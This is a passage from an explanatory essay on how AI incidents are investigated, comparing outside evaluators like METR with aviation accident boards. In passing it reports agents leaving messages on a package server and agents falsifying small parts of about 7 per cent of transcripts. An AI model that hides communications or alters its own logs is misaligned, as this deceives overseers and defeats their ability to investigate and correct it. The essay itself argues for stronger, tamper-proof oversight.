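Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could raise questions before an incident, much as the FAA's Technical Advisory Boards can during certification. An outside evaluator with continuing access to OpenAI's systems in May or June might have asked why agents were leaving messages on a package server.

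An outside evaluator can share a developer's mistaken beliefs, as Irregular shared Anthropic's about the internet connection. Evaluators therefore need the authority to test such beliefs and access to more than the material a developer selects.

METR's work at OpenAI shows how much the terms of an outside investigation matter. Its team spent six days on site instead of the planned two, and OpenAI shared more data when the investigators pointed out gaps. But OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered, excluded its own investigation and planned fixes from the scope, and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment, although it accepted free computing credits worth about $400,000. It says that concern about discouraging future cooperation affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

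Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants these investigations to examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures would address the causes, which METR could not do in its OpenAI investigation.

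AI companies still give investigators access voluntarily, whereas air accident investigators do not need the manufacturer's permission. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's call for mandatory national safety requirements. If such a law gave investigators access after serious test incidents, it would bring to AI an aviation practice that no developer can establish alone.

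Investigators of AI incidents also need logs that the agents cannot write to. A flight recorder is useful partly because the systems it monitors have no reason to alter its data. AI investigators can search millions of transcripts, while KNKT had data from only a few flights, but METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.
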